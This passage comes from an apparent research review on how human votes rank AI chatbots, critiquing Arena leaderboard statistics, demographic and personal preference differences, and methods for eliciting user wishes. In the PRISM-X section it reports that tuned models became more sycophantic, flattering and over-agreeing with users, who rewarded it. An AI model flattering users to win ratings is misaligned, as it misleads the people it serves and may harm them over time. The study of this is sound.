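The experiment suggests that people's explanations are a poor guide to why they voted as they did. It is weaker evidence about the votes themselves, because participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and a person can have a reason for choosing one of two unfamiliar texts and later forget which one they chose. By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of those who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice.

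### Which unsettled votes matter

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people judge clear differences in quality fairly consistently, and Boerstler and colleagues' results on easy pairs also suggest this. Ghafouri and colleagues' criticism therefore does little to undermine a test with an answer key or a large gap on a leaderboard. But a difference may be clear only to someone who can check it, and some of Arena's voters preferred a wrong maths answer to a right one.

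People who change their answers can still have a preference. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a ranking can represent as a gap of about 190 points on the Elo scale. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object to treating people with no preference this way, or choices that depend on things like wording or the order of the answers.

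Researchers would need to repeat a question many times to tell weak preferences from absent ones, because a single repeat can't separate them. Ignoring the "about the same" option, we would see 68% agreement between the two answers if each person chose their favoured answer 80% of the time, or if 36% of people had a fixed preference and the rest chose at random. If people answered ten times, about 11% would give the same answer every time in the first case and 36% in the second.

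The effect on a ranking depends on how people without a preference vote. Suppose half of the voters have a view and favour A by 64% to 36%, while the rest choose at random. A's share falls to 57% and its rating lead shrinks from about 100 points to 49, but it stays ahead. If the voters without a view instead choose the longer answer 70% of the time, and B writes longer answers, A's share falls to 47% and B takes the lead, and collecting more votes would make the operator more confident in this wrong order.

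Operators could look for such voters by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. That is cheap for a company with paid raters, but most visitors to Arena don't cast 20 votes in total, so a voting site would have to recruit a panel, or pool repeats from many people to find out which kinds of question produce unstable votes.

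The operator would then have to decide what to do with unstable voters. Removing them can distort the results, which the phrase "inconsistent raters" tends to obscure. In the kidney study, people were less stable on the choices they found difficult. Many of them were probably torn between two patients with good claims rather than indifferent. A voter who sees merit in both a short answer and a full explanation may also change sides from one day to the next. Her votes correctly show that either system would suit her about equally well. If the operator removes people like her, the remaining votes will make users look more divided than they are.

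## How much users really disagree about which system is better

Two people who want the same thing will still vote differently, because they see different answers and because each would vote differently on some questions on another day. To show that users want different things, a study therefore has to find more disagreement than there would be among users who want the same thing, and some of the most quoted figures don't meet that standard.

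### One ranking per person

Gârbacea and colleagues studied the 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes. For each user, they ranked up to 20 systems using only that person's votes, then compared the result with the ranking based on everyone's votes.

They did this with both the original Elo procedure, which starts every system at 1,000 points and adjusts two ratings after each vote, and the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. The average rank correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a system. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites the 0.04 as evidence that human rankings depend on who votes.

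But each personal ranking is based on very few votes. The 115 users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each. Each vote compares two systems, so 59 votes give each of 20 systems about six comparisons.

Suppose all 115 users agreed perfectly, so that the same 20 scores applied to everyone. Suppose also that these scores were evenly spaced over 400 Elo points, the site paired systems at random and every vote had a winner. The best system would then win about 75% of its matches and the worst about 25%. Over six matches, the best should average three more wins than losses, and the worst three more losses than wins.

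Luck blurs this picture. A system's balance of wins over losses has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 2.4 from luck alone, while the expected balances of the 20 systems have a standard deviation of only 1.85. The correlation between one user's results and the true scores is therefore about

1.85 / √(1.85² + 2.4²) ≈ 0.61

or 0.59 as a rank correlation. An Elo rating built from so few votes is close to a simple balance of wins over losses, because each vote moves the winner up and the loser down by about 16 points.

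Ties lower the figure further. In later Arena data, 17% of votes were ties and another 15% rejected both answers (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*). The table assumes that a third of votes have no winner. It shows the rank correlation to expect from users who agree completely, depending on how many votes they cast and how far apart the best and worst systems really are.

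| Votes per user | 300 points apart | 400 points apart | 600 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 59 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 380 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A few heavy users raise the average to 59 prompts (the most active wrote 380), so most of the 115 users belong between the first two rows. The observed average of 0.43 is about what we would see if all users agreed and the systems were 300 or 400 points apart. If the systems were 600 points apart, it would be consistent with a moderate amount of real disagreement.

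The Bradley-Terry figure is harder to explain, because the same votes shouldn't give 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual tastes, while Elo smooths them towards the crowd's ranking. But they calculated each person's Elo ratings from that person's votes alone, with every system starting at the same rating, so nothing in the method could pull those ratings towards the crowd's ranking.

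The Bradley-Terry model has trouble with small samples. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that when one system wins every comparison with another, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. A system that wins all its matches likewise gets an infinite score, so the software has to cap the scores somewhere. A system with a 75% chance of winning each match has an 18% chance of winning six out of six, and a user with 25 votes gives each system only two or three matches.

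Even this doesn't explain a correlation near zero, since an unbeaten system would still rank near the top, as a good system should. The correlation of 0.04 is weak evidence about what users want because it probably reflects a problem in fitting or comparing the scores, though none is evident from the published description.

Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether their averages differed from zero, but that doesn't show what identical users would have scored. They could have assigned the votes at random to 115 imaginary users and repeated the analysis, or split each real user's votes in half to see whether the halves agreed with each other more than with the crowd, but they report neither check.

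They also trained a program to predict a person's ranking from the topics and style of her prompts. Its errors were smaller than those of a simple average, by 35% for the Elo ratings and 12% for the Bradley-Terry scores. But they measured this on the same 18 users they had used to choose the program's settings, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

### Votes that cancel out

Moondra and colleagues compared groups of votes instead of individuals. They used a later Arena release, with 89,193 decisive votes on 52 systems and prompts in 116 languages. They found that 72% of these votes cancelled out, meaning that each vote for one system over another was offset by a vote for the opposite preference.

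Identical voters could produce this figure, so it doesn't prove that the public is deeply divided. If 100 people each have a 64% chance of choosing A, about 64 will choose A and 36 will choose B. The 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. If A and B were equally good, nearly all the votes would cancel. Arena also tends to pair systems of similar strength, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, and this raises the share of votes that cancel.

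They also argue that the top 50 systems are practically indistinguishable. On Arena's website in May 2026, first place led 50th place by 50 points, which they convert to a 53% chance that the first-place system wins. The usual Elo formula gives 57%, because it uses 10 where their conversion uses *e*. Their conversion table also gives a 400-point lead a 73% chance of winning, although elsewhere they describe 400 points as odds of ten to one, or 91%.

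In their own fitted ranking, first and 50th place are 268 points apart. That gives the leader an 82% chance of beating the 50th-place system by the Elo formula, and 66% even by their own conversion. People seem to agree that the top systems in this dataset are better than those near the bottom.

### Wider gaps within a language

Moondra and colleagues divided the votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these, and fitted a separate ranking to each of 388 groups. They measured agreement within a group by the gap between its highest and lowest scores, because when voters agree, the better system wins nearly every time and the scores spread out. Groups based on language had far wider gaps than the overall ranking.

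Some of this must be noise. Moondra and colleagues report that the gaps within languages were two orders of magnitude larger than the overall gap, which was 277 points. A gap a hundred times larger would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one, and no group of people is that unanimous. They included any group with at least 50 votes. With 50 votes on 52 systems, each system has about two matches, and one that wins both can get an enormous score.

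One of their examples shows how few comparisons some of these rankings rest on. Among Italian prompts for creative writing, a version of Llama 4 had beaten GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 had beaten an Amazon system. Nobody had compared either of the first two with either of the others, but the ranking model still put all four in order.

Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with random groups of votes, which had much narrower gaps. This is the right kind of check, but it works only if the random groups are as small as the language groups, and they don't give the sizes. They also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With 52 adjustable scores and 50 votes, a ranking can fit almost any set of votes. A fairer test would use votes left out of the fitting.

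Arena's data don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as coming from a separate user. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether conflicting votes reflect differences between users or inconsistency within one user. In a rarely used language, a single enthusiast could have cast many of the votes.

There is still good reason to expect language to matter. A system that writes excellent English may write clumsy Polish, so Polish speakers may need a different ranking even if they want the same things as English speakers. The top five systems overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another, and Grok 4, third overall, came last among votes in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses the same Arena release more cautiously. It keeps only 23 systems, so that pairs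 have enough votes, and compares the four most common prompt languages (English, Polish, Russian and Chinese). It also finds that preferences differ between the groups.

### Five rankings for almost everybody

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one suits nearly every voter. Local stability has a similar aim, but it gives large groups places within a single list. In the portfolio method, a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner at least a set probability of winning, such as 65%. An algorithm chooses from the overall ranking and the rankings of the 388 groups until the set covers enough votes. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking alone.

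A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings predicted the result, which makes high coverage easy to achieve. Five random rankings of the 52 systems would cover about 97% of votes if each had gaps large enough to predict a winner confidently for every pair. Each ranking would have an even chance of predicting a given voter's choice, so all five would be wrong only (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 3%.

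The measure also penalises accurate rankings. If everyone has a 64% chance of choosing A over B, the best possible ranking gives A a 64% chance, and at a threshold of 65% it covers none of their votes. A ranking that wrongly gave A a 95% chance would cover 64% of them.

One of the portfolios of five consists of rankings from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian specialist knowledge. These five groups are unlikely to represent the main tastes of Arena's users, many of whom write in English. The computer more likely selected them because small groups produce extreme scores.

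Moondra and colleagues also chose portfolios of systems. Six systems chosen by one method covered 39% of votes and six chosen by another covered 61%, compared with 21% for the top six overall. But they used the same 389 rankings to estimate what each voter would think of systems she hadn't seen, so these figures have the same weakness. A small set of rankings might still serve readers better than one, but the coverage figures can't show how many rankings are needed or which one each user should read.

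### Older and younger users

The HUMAINE study had a stronger design because it recorded who the voters were. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that representative panels matter.

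Each participant chose a topic and held the same conversation with two of 28 systems, sending at least three messages, then picked a winner or a tie on four aspects of the conversation and overall. Petrova and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and adjusts each system's score for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. When there was little evidence that a group differed from the others, the model moved that group's results towards everyone else's, which guards against the extreme scores that small groups produce.

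Age made the most difference. On average, a system's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, ranking first among them in both countries.

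Chance alone will shift some ranks between groups, especially in the lower half of the ranking, where many systems were too close to separate. Petrova and colleagues don't say how far ranks would shift between random groups of participants, but the figures for ethnicity and politics give a rough idea, since chance affects them too. Chance should affect age less, if anything, because each country had only three age bands, each with plenty of votes. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real.

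The average shift is also fairly small, since random ordering of the 28 systems would produce one of more than nine places. If the shifts are spread reasonably evenly across systems, 2.8 places corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.9 between an age group's ranking and the overall one, and the other two figures correspond to about 0.98 and 0.97. A 60-year-old who relied on the overall ranking would rarely make a very poor choice.

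Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the clear overall winner, with a 95.6% probability of being the best system. Petrova and colleagues report in their results that it led on every aspect they measured, though in their discussion they name a DeepSeek system as the leader on communication style. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks. So people can largely agree on which system they prefer even when their preference differs from the benchmark rankings.

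Participants declared a tie in only 10% of overall verdicts but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary chat about cooking or sport gives them little to judge a system's ethics by. Older people declared slightly more ties overall, 12.5% compared with 9.7% among the youngest group.

Age itself may not be the cause. Participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked about different things, such as their health. If so, part of the difference between age groups comes from what they asked about, and a leaderboard could account for it by letting readers choose their topic.

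### Tuning a system to one person

If people want very different things, a system adapted to one person should please her much more than a system adapted to everybody. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with people whose preferences they already had on record. The original PRISM dataset contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to talk to four systems without knowing which was which:

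- a standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta
- the same model with further training on everybody's PRISM ratings pooled together
- the same model with further training on those ratings, plus a learned set of numbers that represented the individual participant
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant added to its instructions

Each participant talked about four subjects, including their own values and emotional wellbeing. For each subject, they first picked a favourite from the four systems' opening answers. They then continued talking to all four systems, ranked them and rated each out of 100.

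| System | Favourite after opening answer | Rating compared with standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Tuning on pooled ratings produced about three quarters of the improvement that individual tuning did. Individual tuning added 1.46 points out of 100. After the full conversations, participants were not clearly more likely to rank the individually tuned system first. They would have paid about ten cents a week more for it than for the pooled version, a difference that could be due to chance.

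The small margin suggests that people in many countries want many of the same things from a chatbot. Outdated preferences don't seem to explain the margin, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still applied. But the test could have missed real differences, because PRISM contains only about 45 ratings per person, all of short answers, and the model was small. Kirk and colleagues also point out that the pooled version may have adapted to people indirectly. If people with different tastes ask different questions, a model can learn what suits each kind of question without data on who is asking.

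Participants' inconsistency also limits how large the measured benefit could be. Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the four systems with the order implied by that person's ratings of the same conversations. The two had the same favourite in only 68.8% of cases. When a person's favourite changes that often between two questions in one session, even perfectly personalised systems would win by modest margins.

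Both kinds of tuning also made answers longer, by about 50 characters in the opening turn compared with the standard model's average of 306. With each extra 100 characters, the odds that participants would choose an opening answer rose by 57%. The tuned models also became more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and behaved more like friends than tools. Participants preferred answers with these traits too, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

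Controlling for answer length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage, while the individually tuned model kept a clear lead over the standard one. So some of the apparent shared taste was a liking for longer answers, and individual taste mattered a little more than the raw figures suggest. Wide agreement on a leaderboard may likewise reflect a common weakness for length and flattery, which could harm users over months of use.

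Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users, giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and asking it to act as that person. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four systems in almost the same order as the real participants, although one version swapped the two tuned models. They were much worse at representing individuals. When GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite system 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it held its own conversations instead, the figure was 32%.

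The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones. They preferred general policy debates such as universal basic income and avoided subjects such as abortion. They also strongly favoured whichever system came first, ranking it best in 45% of their own conversations and the last system best in only 7%. An operator who used them to make up for missing votes could get a plausible overall ranking, but could not use it to find out how much people disagree.

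### Tastes inferred from anonymous votes

The newest evidence for large individual differences comes from Fradkin and colleagues (2026), who analysed about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Their model allows users to differ in how much weight they give to accuracy, length, formatting and the system itself. Their estimates suggest that people differ a lot over style. An average user would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users would rather not have the table. About 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers.

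Fradkin and colleagues infer differences in users' tastes from voting patterns across all users. If half the users love tables and half hate them, votes between an answer with a table and one without will depend less on accuracy than other votes do. The researchers use a model to estimate how varied tastes must be to produce this pattern.

They then predicted how a router that picked from ten systems' answers to each prompt would compare with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single choice. A router that used only the prompt would win 54% of the time. One that also used information about the user's tastes would win 65%, so on these estimates most of the benefit comes from the information about the user.

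These are predictions for 1,000 simulated users, and Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes to check them. The analysis also treats every vote as though it came from a different person, so someone who wants a table on Monday and plain text on Tuesday looks the same as two people with opposite tastes. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may include such changes of mind. A router that relied on a person's past choices could not use any variation that came from these changes.

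*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines cases where a single score per system fails to predict how Arena users vote between closely related systems. This could happen because voters differ from one another or because of how each person compares two similar answers. Arena's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even if the estimates are right, they are stronger evidence that users disagree about answers than that they disagree about systems. The router that knew the user's tastes still won 61% of the time when all ten answers it chose from came from Gemini. It would win 55% of the time, a gap of about 35 Elo points, if it had to give each user a single system for everything, and only 53% if it had to learn the user's tastes from 40 votes. Fradkin and colleagues also put a description of the user's tastes in the prompt, which gave Gemini a predicted win rate of 68% against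 its ordinary answers. Much of that gain came from users' preferences about links.

Written descriptions of the user failed in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment used smaller models, and the descriptions led to shorter answers. A more capable system might satisfy both the shopper who wants "£204" and the pupil who wants to see the method, provided each tells it what she wants. They would then have no reason to disagree about which system is better, even though they want different answers.

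### Which differences hold up

The evidence is strongest for differences between tasks. Frick and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt rankings beat the overall ranking on votes their model had not seen. A model that had learned only noise would have failed this test. The benefit of ranking by prompt is small on average, as the 54% for Fradkin and colleagues' prompt router suggests, and larger where the system that usually leads is weak.

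Language probably matters too, especially when a system writes one language much better than another. An operator could reasonably publish separate rankings for languages with thousands of votes, but for a language with only 50 votes, the overall ranking is likely to be a better guide than a separate one.

The evidence on age comes from a large sample, and the clearest examples follow the same pattern in two countries, but nobody has shown that the pattern holds elsewhere or for newer systems. Differences by ethnicity and politics look too small to justify separate leaderboards, at least for everyday conversation in the United States and Britain. People might disagree more about answers to political questions.

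There is little evidence that most individuals have rankings of their own, unrelated to everyone else's. If they did, people should agree with their own earlier votes far more often than strangers do. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI systems that search the web, three experts judged 100 pairs of answers that users had already voted on. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the small repeat test described earlier, people who judged the same answers again after three days also agreed with themselves 68% of the time. The two studies used different people, questions and systems, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign of a large gap.

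A direct test would need far more votes from each person. With 20 systems spread evenly over 400 points, a user would have to cast nearly 500 decisive votes before a ranking based on them could be expected to have a correlation of 0.9 with her true preferences. An Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each.

Repeated votes would also show how firmly people hold their preferences. Suppose 60% of users choose A over B 82% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 95% of the time. A wins 51% of all votes, but the second group's preference is almost twice as strong on the Bradley-Terry scale, so B is better on average. One vote per person can't reveal this, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao prove that each halving of the gap between the systems adds only a roughly fixed number to the repeats needed for each person and task. A paid panel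 could provide enough repeated votes to compare a handful of leading systems.

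## Whether people can say what they want before they see it

An operator who needs hundreds of votes to learn one person's tastes could try asking her instead. Many tools already rely on people to describe what they want, including leaderboards that let readers set the weights, automatic judges that take written criteria, and chatbot settings pages. This works only if people can describe what they want before they see any answers, and if their descriptions match what they later prefer.

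### How a need shrinks into a request

Librarians met this problem long before chatbots existed. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, published in 1968, drew on long taped interviews with specialist librarians about how they find out what a visitor is after. He described four levels of need:

1. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction, which the visitor probably can't put into words.
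2. The conscious need is one she can describe to herself or a colleague, though in a rambling way.
3. The formalised need is a clear statement of what she doesn't know.
4. The compromised need is the question she actually brings to the desk, reworded to suit what she thinks the library's files can deliver.

A good librarian starts from the compromised question and works back to what the visitor wants. One visitor asked for material on "contact terminals". The librarian, who had experience in radio engineering, suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before learning that the visitor meant wrapped ones. He easily rejected the wrong types, even though he hadn't named the right one at the start.

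Taylor also thought it was a mistake to treat a question and the relevance of its answer as single events, because a person's need changes as information comes in. Most AI benchmarks treat them this way, since they fix the request in advance and score one reply. Taylor based his account on what librarians told him, and he had no figures on how often a first question is misleading.

Someone typing a request to a language model may know much less about what it could produce than a library visitor knows about what a library holds. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) divides this difficulty into three gaps. Users may not know how to turn their goal into a task the system can carry out, which words will get the result they have in mind, or what a good result would look like. Without a clear picture of a good result, they can't judge whether the one on their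 screen could be better.

Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of a toast for a friend's retirement party. A bare request produces a generic toast. The user can get a better one by specifying five minutes, a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course, but to do that she has to plan the toast in her head, which is much of the work she hoped to avoid. So a short request is poor evidence that she has no further wishes. The researchers based their account on earlier work in psychology and a look at three existing tools, and didn't measure how wide the gaps they describe are.

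### Four kinds of missing wish

A teacher might ask an AI system to write a speech for a colleague's retirement. Her request could leave out four kinds of wishes, and each kind would take a different step to bring out.

| Kind of wish | In the teacher's case | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Known but unsaid | The head has given her five minutes, and she forgot to mention it | A direct question |
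| Vague | She wants the speech "warm, but not too much" | Drafts that differ in warmth |
| Unknown until an option appears | One draft ends by inviting guests to share a memory, and she realises she wants that | A draft or suggestion that includes it |
| Open to trade | She would like to mention both the choir and the school trips, but would drop the trips to save time | A question about which matters more, once both won't fit |

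A questionnaire works only for the wishes she already knows about. She could say correctly and at once how long the speech should be. But if she had to rate how warm it should be on a scale of 0 to 100, she might put 70 just to give an answer, and no one could tell from the data whether she had considered it.

### What people say and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well people's general statements about what they want from AI match their ratings of its answers in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used data from 1,396 participants in PRISM, who had rated 29,347 answers from 21 systems. Before talking to any system, each participant scored the importance of an AI system being factual, safe, creative and so on, from 0 to 100. In each conversation, up to four systems then answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer.

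To test whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important, Chen and colleagues had to measure how factual or safe each answer was. They tried several measures, including a count of features in the text, such as numbers and capitalised words for factual content, or cautionary phrases for safety. They also used the system's reputation, meaning how strongly other participants had felt that its answers showed the quality.

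Measured by the text counts, stated priorities made almost no difference. When a participant placed a quality one standard deviation higher among her priorities, its text count gained on average only 0.09 rating points of extra weight, which could easily be chance. Measured by reputation, the same step added 0.93 points. People who put creativity high on their list did give slightly better ratings to systems that others found creative. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the reputation for some other quality, so it wasn't just a liking for good systems in general. (A third measure, which combined text features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave a result in between.)

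Several of the features that most affected scores weren't in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answers scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Cautionary phrases had almost no effect, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80 out of 100.

Participants' comments were more informative about length. After each conversation they wrote a few sentences of feedback, and a program searched these for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The researchers estimated that a person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length about six points less weight than someone who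 never mentioned it, enough to cancel the usual preference for long answers. The link was weaker but still clear when they used only requests from earlier conversations. It might be stronger with better data, because the program missed roughly four in five of the requests that a human reader found.

People made these comments after reading some answers. The comments show that people can describe a specific preference once they have seen examples, which is easier than describing it in advance. Nobody asked participants at the start how long they wanted answers to be, so we can't tell from PRISM whether they would have known.

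### Why the words and the ratings come apart

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, which could all be partly true:

- People may lack insight into what drives their ratings.
- The text counts may be bad measures of the qualities people had in mind.
- Reputations may do better only because they average many people's impressions, which reduces noise, or because they partly reflect general quality.
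- What people want may vary with the request, so that no single statement covers it.

There is good evidence that the text counts were bad measures. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer, and the count of cautionary phrases had no relation to how safe they found it. Participants did find longer answers more factual. A participant who asks for facts and then rates longer answers higher may therefore be consistent, if she thinks longer answers contain more facts. She may also be wrong about that, and a leaderboard built on her ratings would then contain the same error.

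Context also mattered, with length carrying 1.7 points more weight in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. The advantage of reputations is harder to interpret because reputations for different qualities had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 systems. After the researchers removed general quality, a small attribute-specific effect of 0.29 points remained. Participants may also have had poor insight into their own preferences. Their stated reasons for choosing an answer closely matched how they said they perceived the answer, but barely matched anything measurable in the text. Since they gave both the reasons and the perceptions after choosing, they could have been reporting honestly or making up a story to fit the choice.

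The practical benefit of knowing people's priorities was tiny, though the reputation result might seem encouraging for a leaderboard that asks readers for theirs, since leaderboards rank systems rather than single answers. Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation left out of the training data. A simple model based on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding the participant's stated priorities made no detectable improvement, whether through text counts or reputations. The best personal information they tried, which included the participant's written comments, added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. A better model of everyone's ratings, still with no information about the individual, added 1.11 points, or about one in 90.

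Participants differed in how much weight they put on length. The researchers estimate an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings spread. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, the same share that Fradkin and colleagues inferred from Arena votes. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to tell who those 9% are. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated her taste for length and the other features separately from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Even in simulations where people really differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was only about 0.04.

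So the 0.13 points is a limit on what these methods could learn from a handful of conversations in late 2023, when the systems' answers were short, typically 57 words. Stated wishes may still be useful. Most people in the two-year follow-up to PRISM still stood by the wishes they had written down, and a program that can't predict someone's ratings of short chats might still serve her better if she told it that she had only five minutes for her speech.

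### Interviews

An interviewer might help people mention things they would otherwise leave out when they describe what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues used a language model as the interviewer. The model received the conversation so far and wrote the question it predicted would reveal most about the user's wishes. It could ask an open question or a yes-or-no question, or invent a borderline case for the user to judge. The researchers applied the method to article recommendations, moral judgments and rules for valid email addresses. A borderline case for the teacher might be a joke about her colleague's famous lateness. She may never have thought to write a rule about teasing, but she could say at once whether the joke should stay.

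Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested whether interviewing people about what they want in a social media feed leads to one they like better. Each of 400 American users of X first described a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what made a post good or bad. The other half received written advice to think about much the same things and wrote a second description by themselves. A program built a feed from each description using the same stock of Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds side by side without labels.

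| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview seems to have helped modestly. Among people who had a preference, 62% of those interviewed chose the second feed, compared with 54% of those who received only advice. People also liked 56% of the individual posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their first feeds, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%.

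Participants probably already knew much of what the interview brought out but hadn't said it. One had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was and learned it was northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports news without mentioning that the sports they cared about were American football, basketball, baseball and martial arts, and their first feed was full of soccer. Both could have included these details themselves but hadn't realized a computer would need them.

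Some of the improvement may have come from the model's writing rather than its questions. After each interview, the model wrote a long specification with examples of posts that deserved high, medium and zero marks, while people in the other group wrote their own descriptions. A third group, whose descriptions a model expanded without asking questions, would have shown how much the rewriting contributed.

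More detail could also make a feed worse. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive, and one who wanted *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them after the interview than before. Popowski and colleagues suggest that each added wish diluted the main one, because few of the available posts met them all. The interviewer had invited people to be particular without knowing what was available, and had collected wishes they would happily have traded away. It asked them to mark each wish as "mildly preferred", "preferred" or "essential", but people can't easily judge what is essential until they know what they would have to give up for it.

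Interviewed participants also rated posts from their *first* feed lower than the other group rated theirs. The interview may have helped them notice standards they already had or given them new ones.

### When a question is worth the trouble

Questions take up the user's time, and a system that asked about every detail of a speech would be slower than writing it. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use a simple mathematical model to study the trade-off. A task involves n yes-or-no choices. The system asks the user about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong. Her benefit is

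U = n − k − B

which is the number of choices the system gets right without having to ask. People come in two types with opposite tastes, and each person departs from her type on any one choice with a small probability. One answer therefore tells the system something about all the other choices.

Say the speech involves ten choices, between a formal and a jokey option each time. Formal people prefer the formal option 95% of the time, and jokey people prefer the jokey one equally often. A system that asks nothing should guess whatever suits the larger group. One that asks about a single choice can fill in the other nine to match the answer. These are the average benefits:

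| Users | No question | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Half formal, half jokey | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 90% formal, 10% jokey | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| – the formal 90% | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| – the jokey 10% | 0.5 | 8.1 |

The question is clearly worth asking when formal and jokey users are equally common, but asking it lowers average satisfaction when 90% of users are formal. In that case, a system built to maximise average satisfaction should not ask, and the jokey users will get almost nothing they want. A benchmark that reports average satisfaction would give the top rank to the system that doesn't ask.

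An evaluator who cares about the worst-served users could score the systems differently. Park and colleagues tried this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out each person's two favorites, and each question subtracted 0.3 of what a correct guess added to the score. Four questions gave the highest average benefit, but asking about all ten kinds became best when the scoring strongly penalized inequality. In their two-type model, where each question subtracts as much as a correct guess adds, the best number of questions eventually falls back to zero as concern for the worst-off becomes extreme.

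The model assumes that the system knows how common each type is and that users know their own tastes, so it fits the teacher's five-minute limit much better than her wish for a speech that is warm but not too warm. In practice, a vague answer would take her as much effort as a clear one and give the system less information, which strengthens the case for saying nothing or using some other method.

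### Showing drafts

Another method is to show people something and see how they react. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to do this for users who have not yet worked out what they want. In their example, a user wants an essay in a "unique tone" but can't say what that means, so asking her "What kind of unique tone?" would not have helped. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, she realises that she wants to reveal something personal while keeping her feelings in check.

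Training on this skill requires many conversations in which the researchers know what the user would want if she thought of it. Kim and colleagues therefore simulate the users:

1. They take a finished piece of work, such as a short story, and have a language model list everything specific about it.
2. The model turns each item into a chain of increasingly general wishes. "Includes a tabby cat" might lead back through "a cat" and "a pet" to "an animal".
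3. A simulated user starts out aware of only the most general wishes and can mention nothing else.
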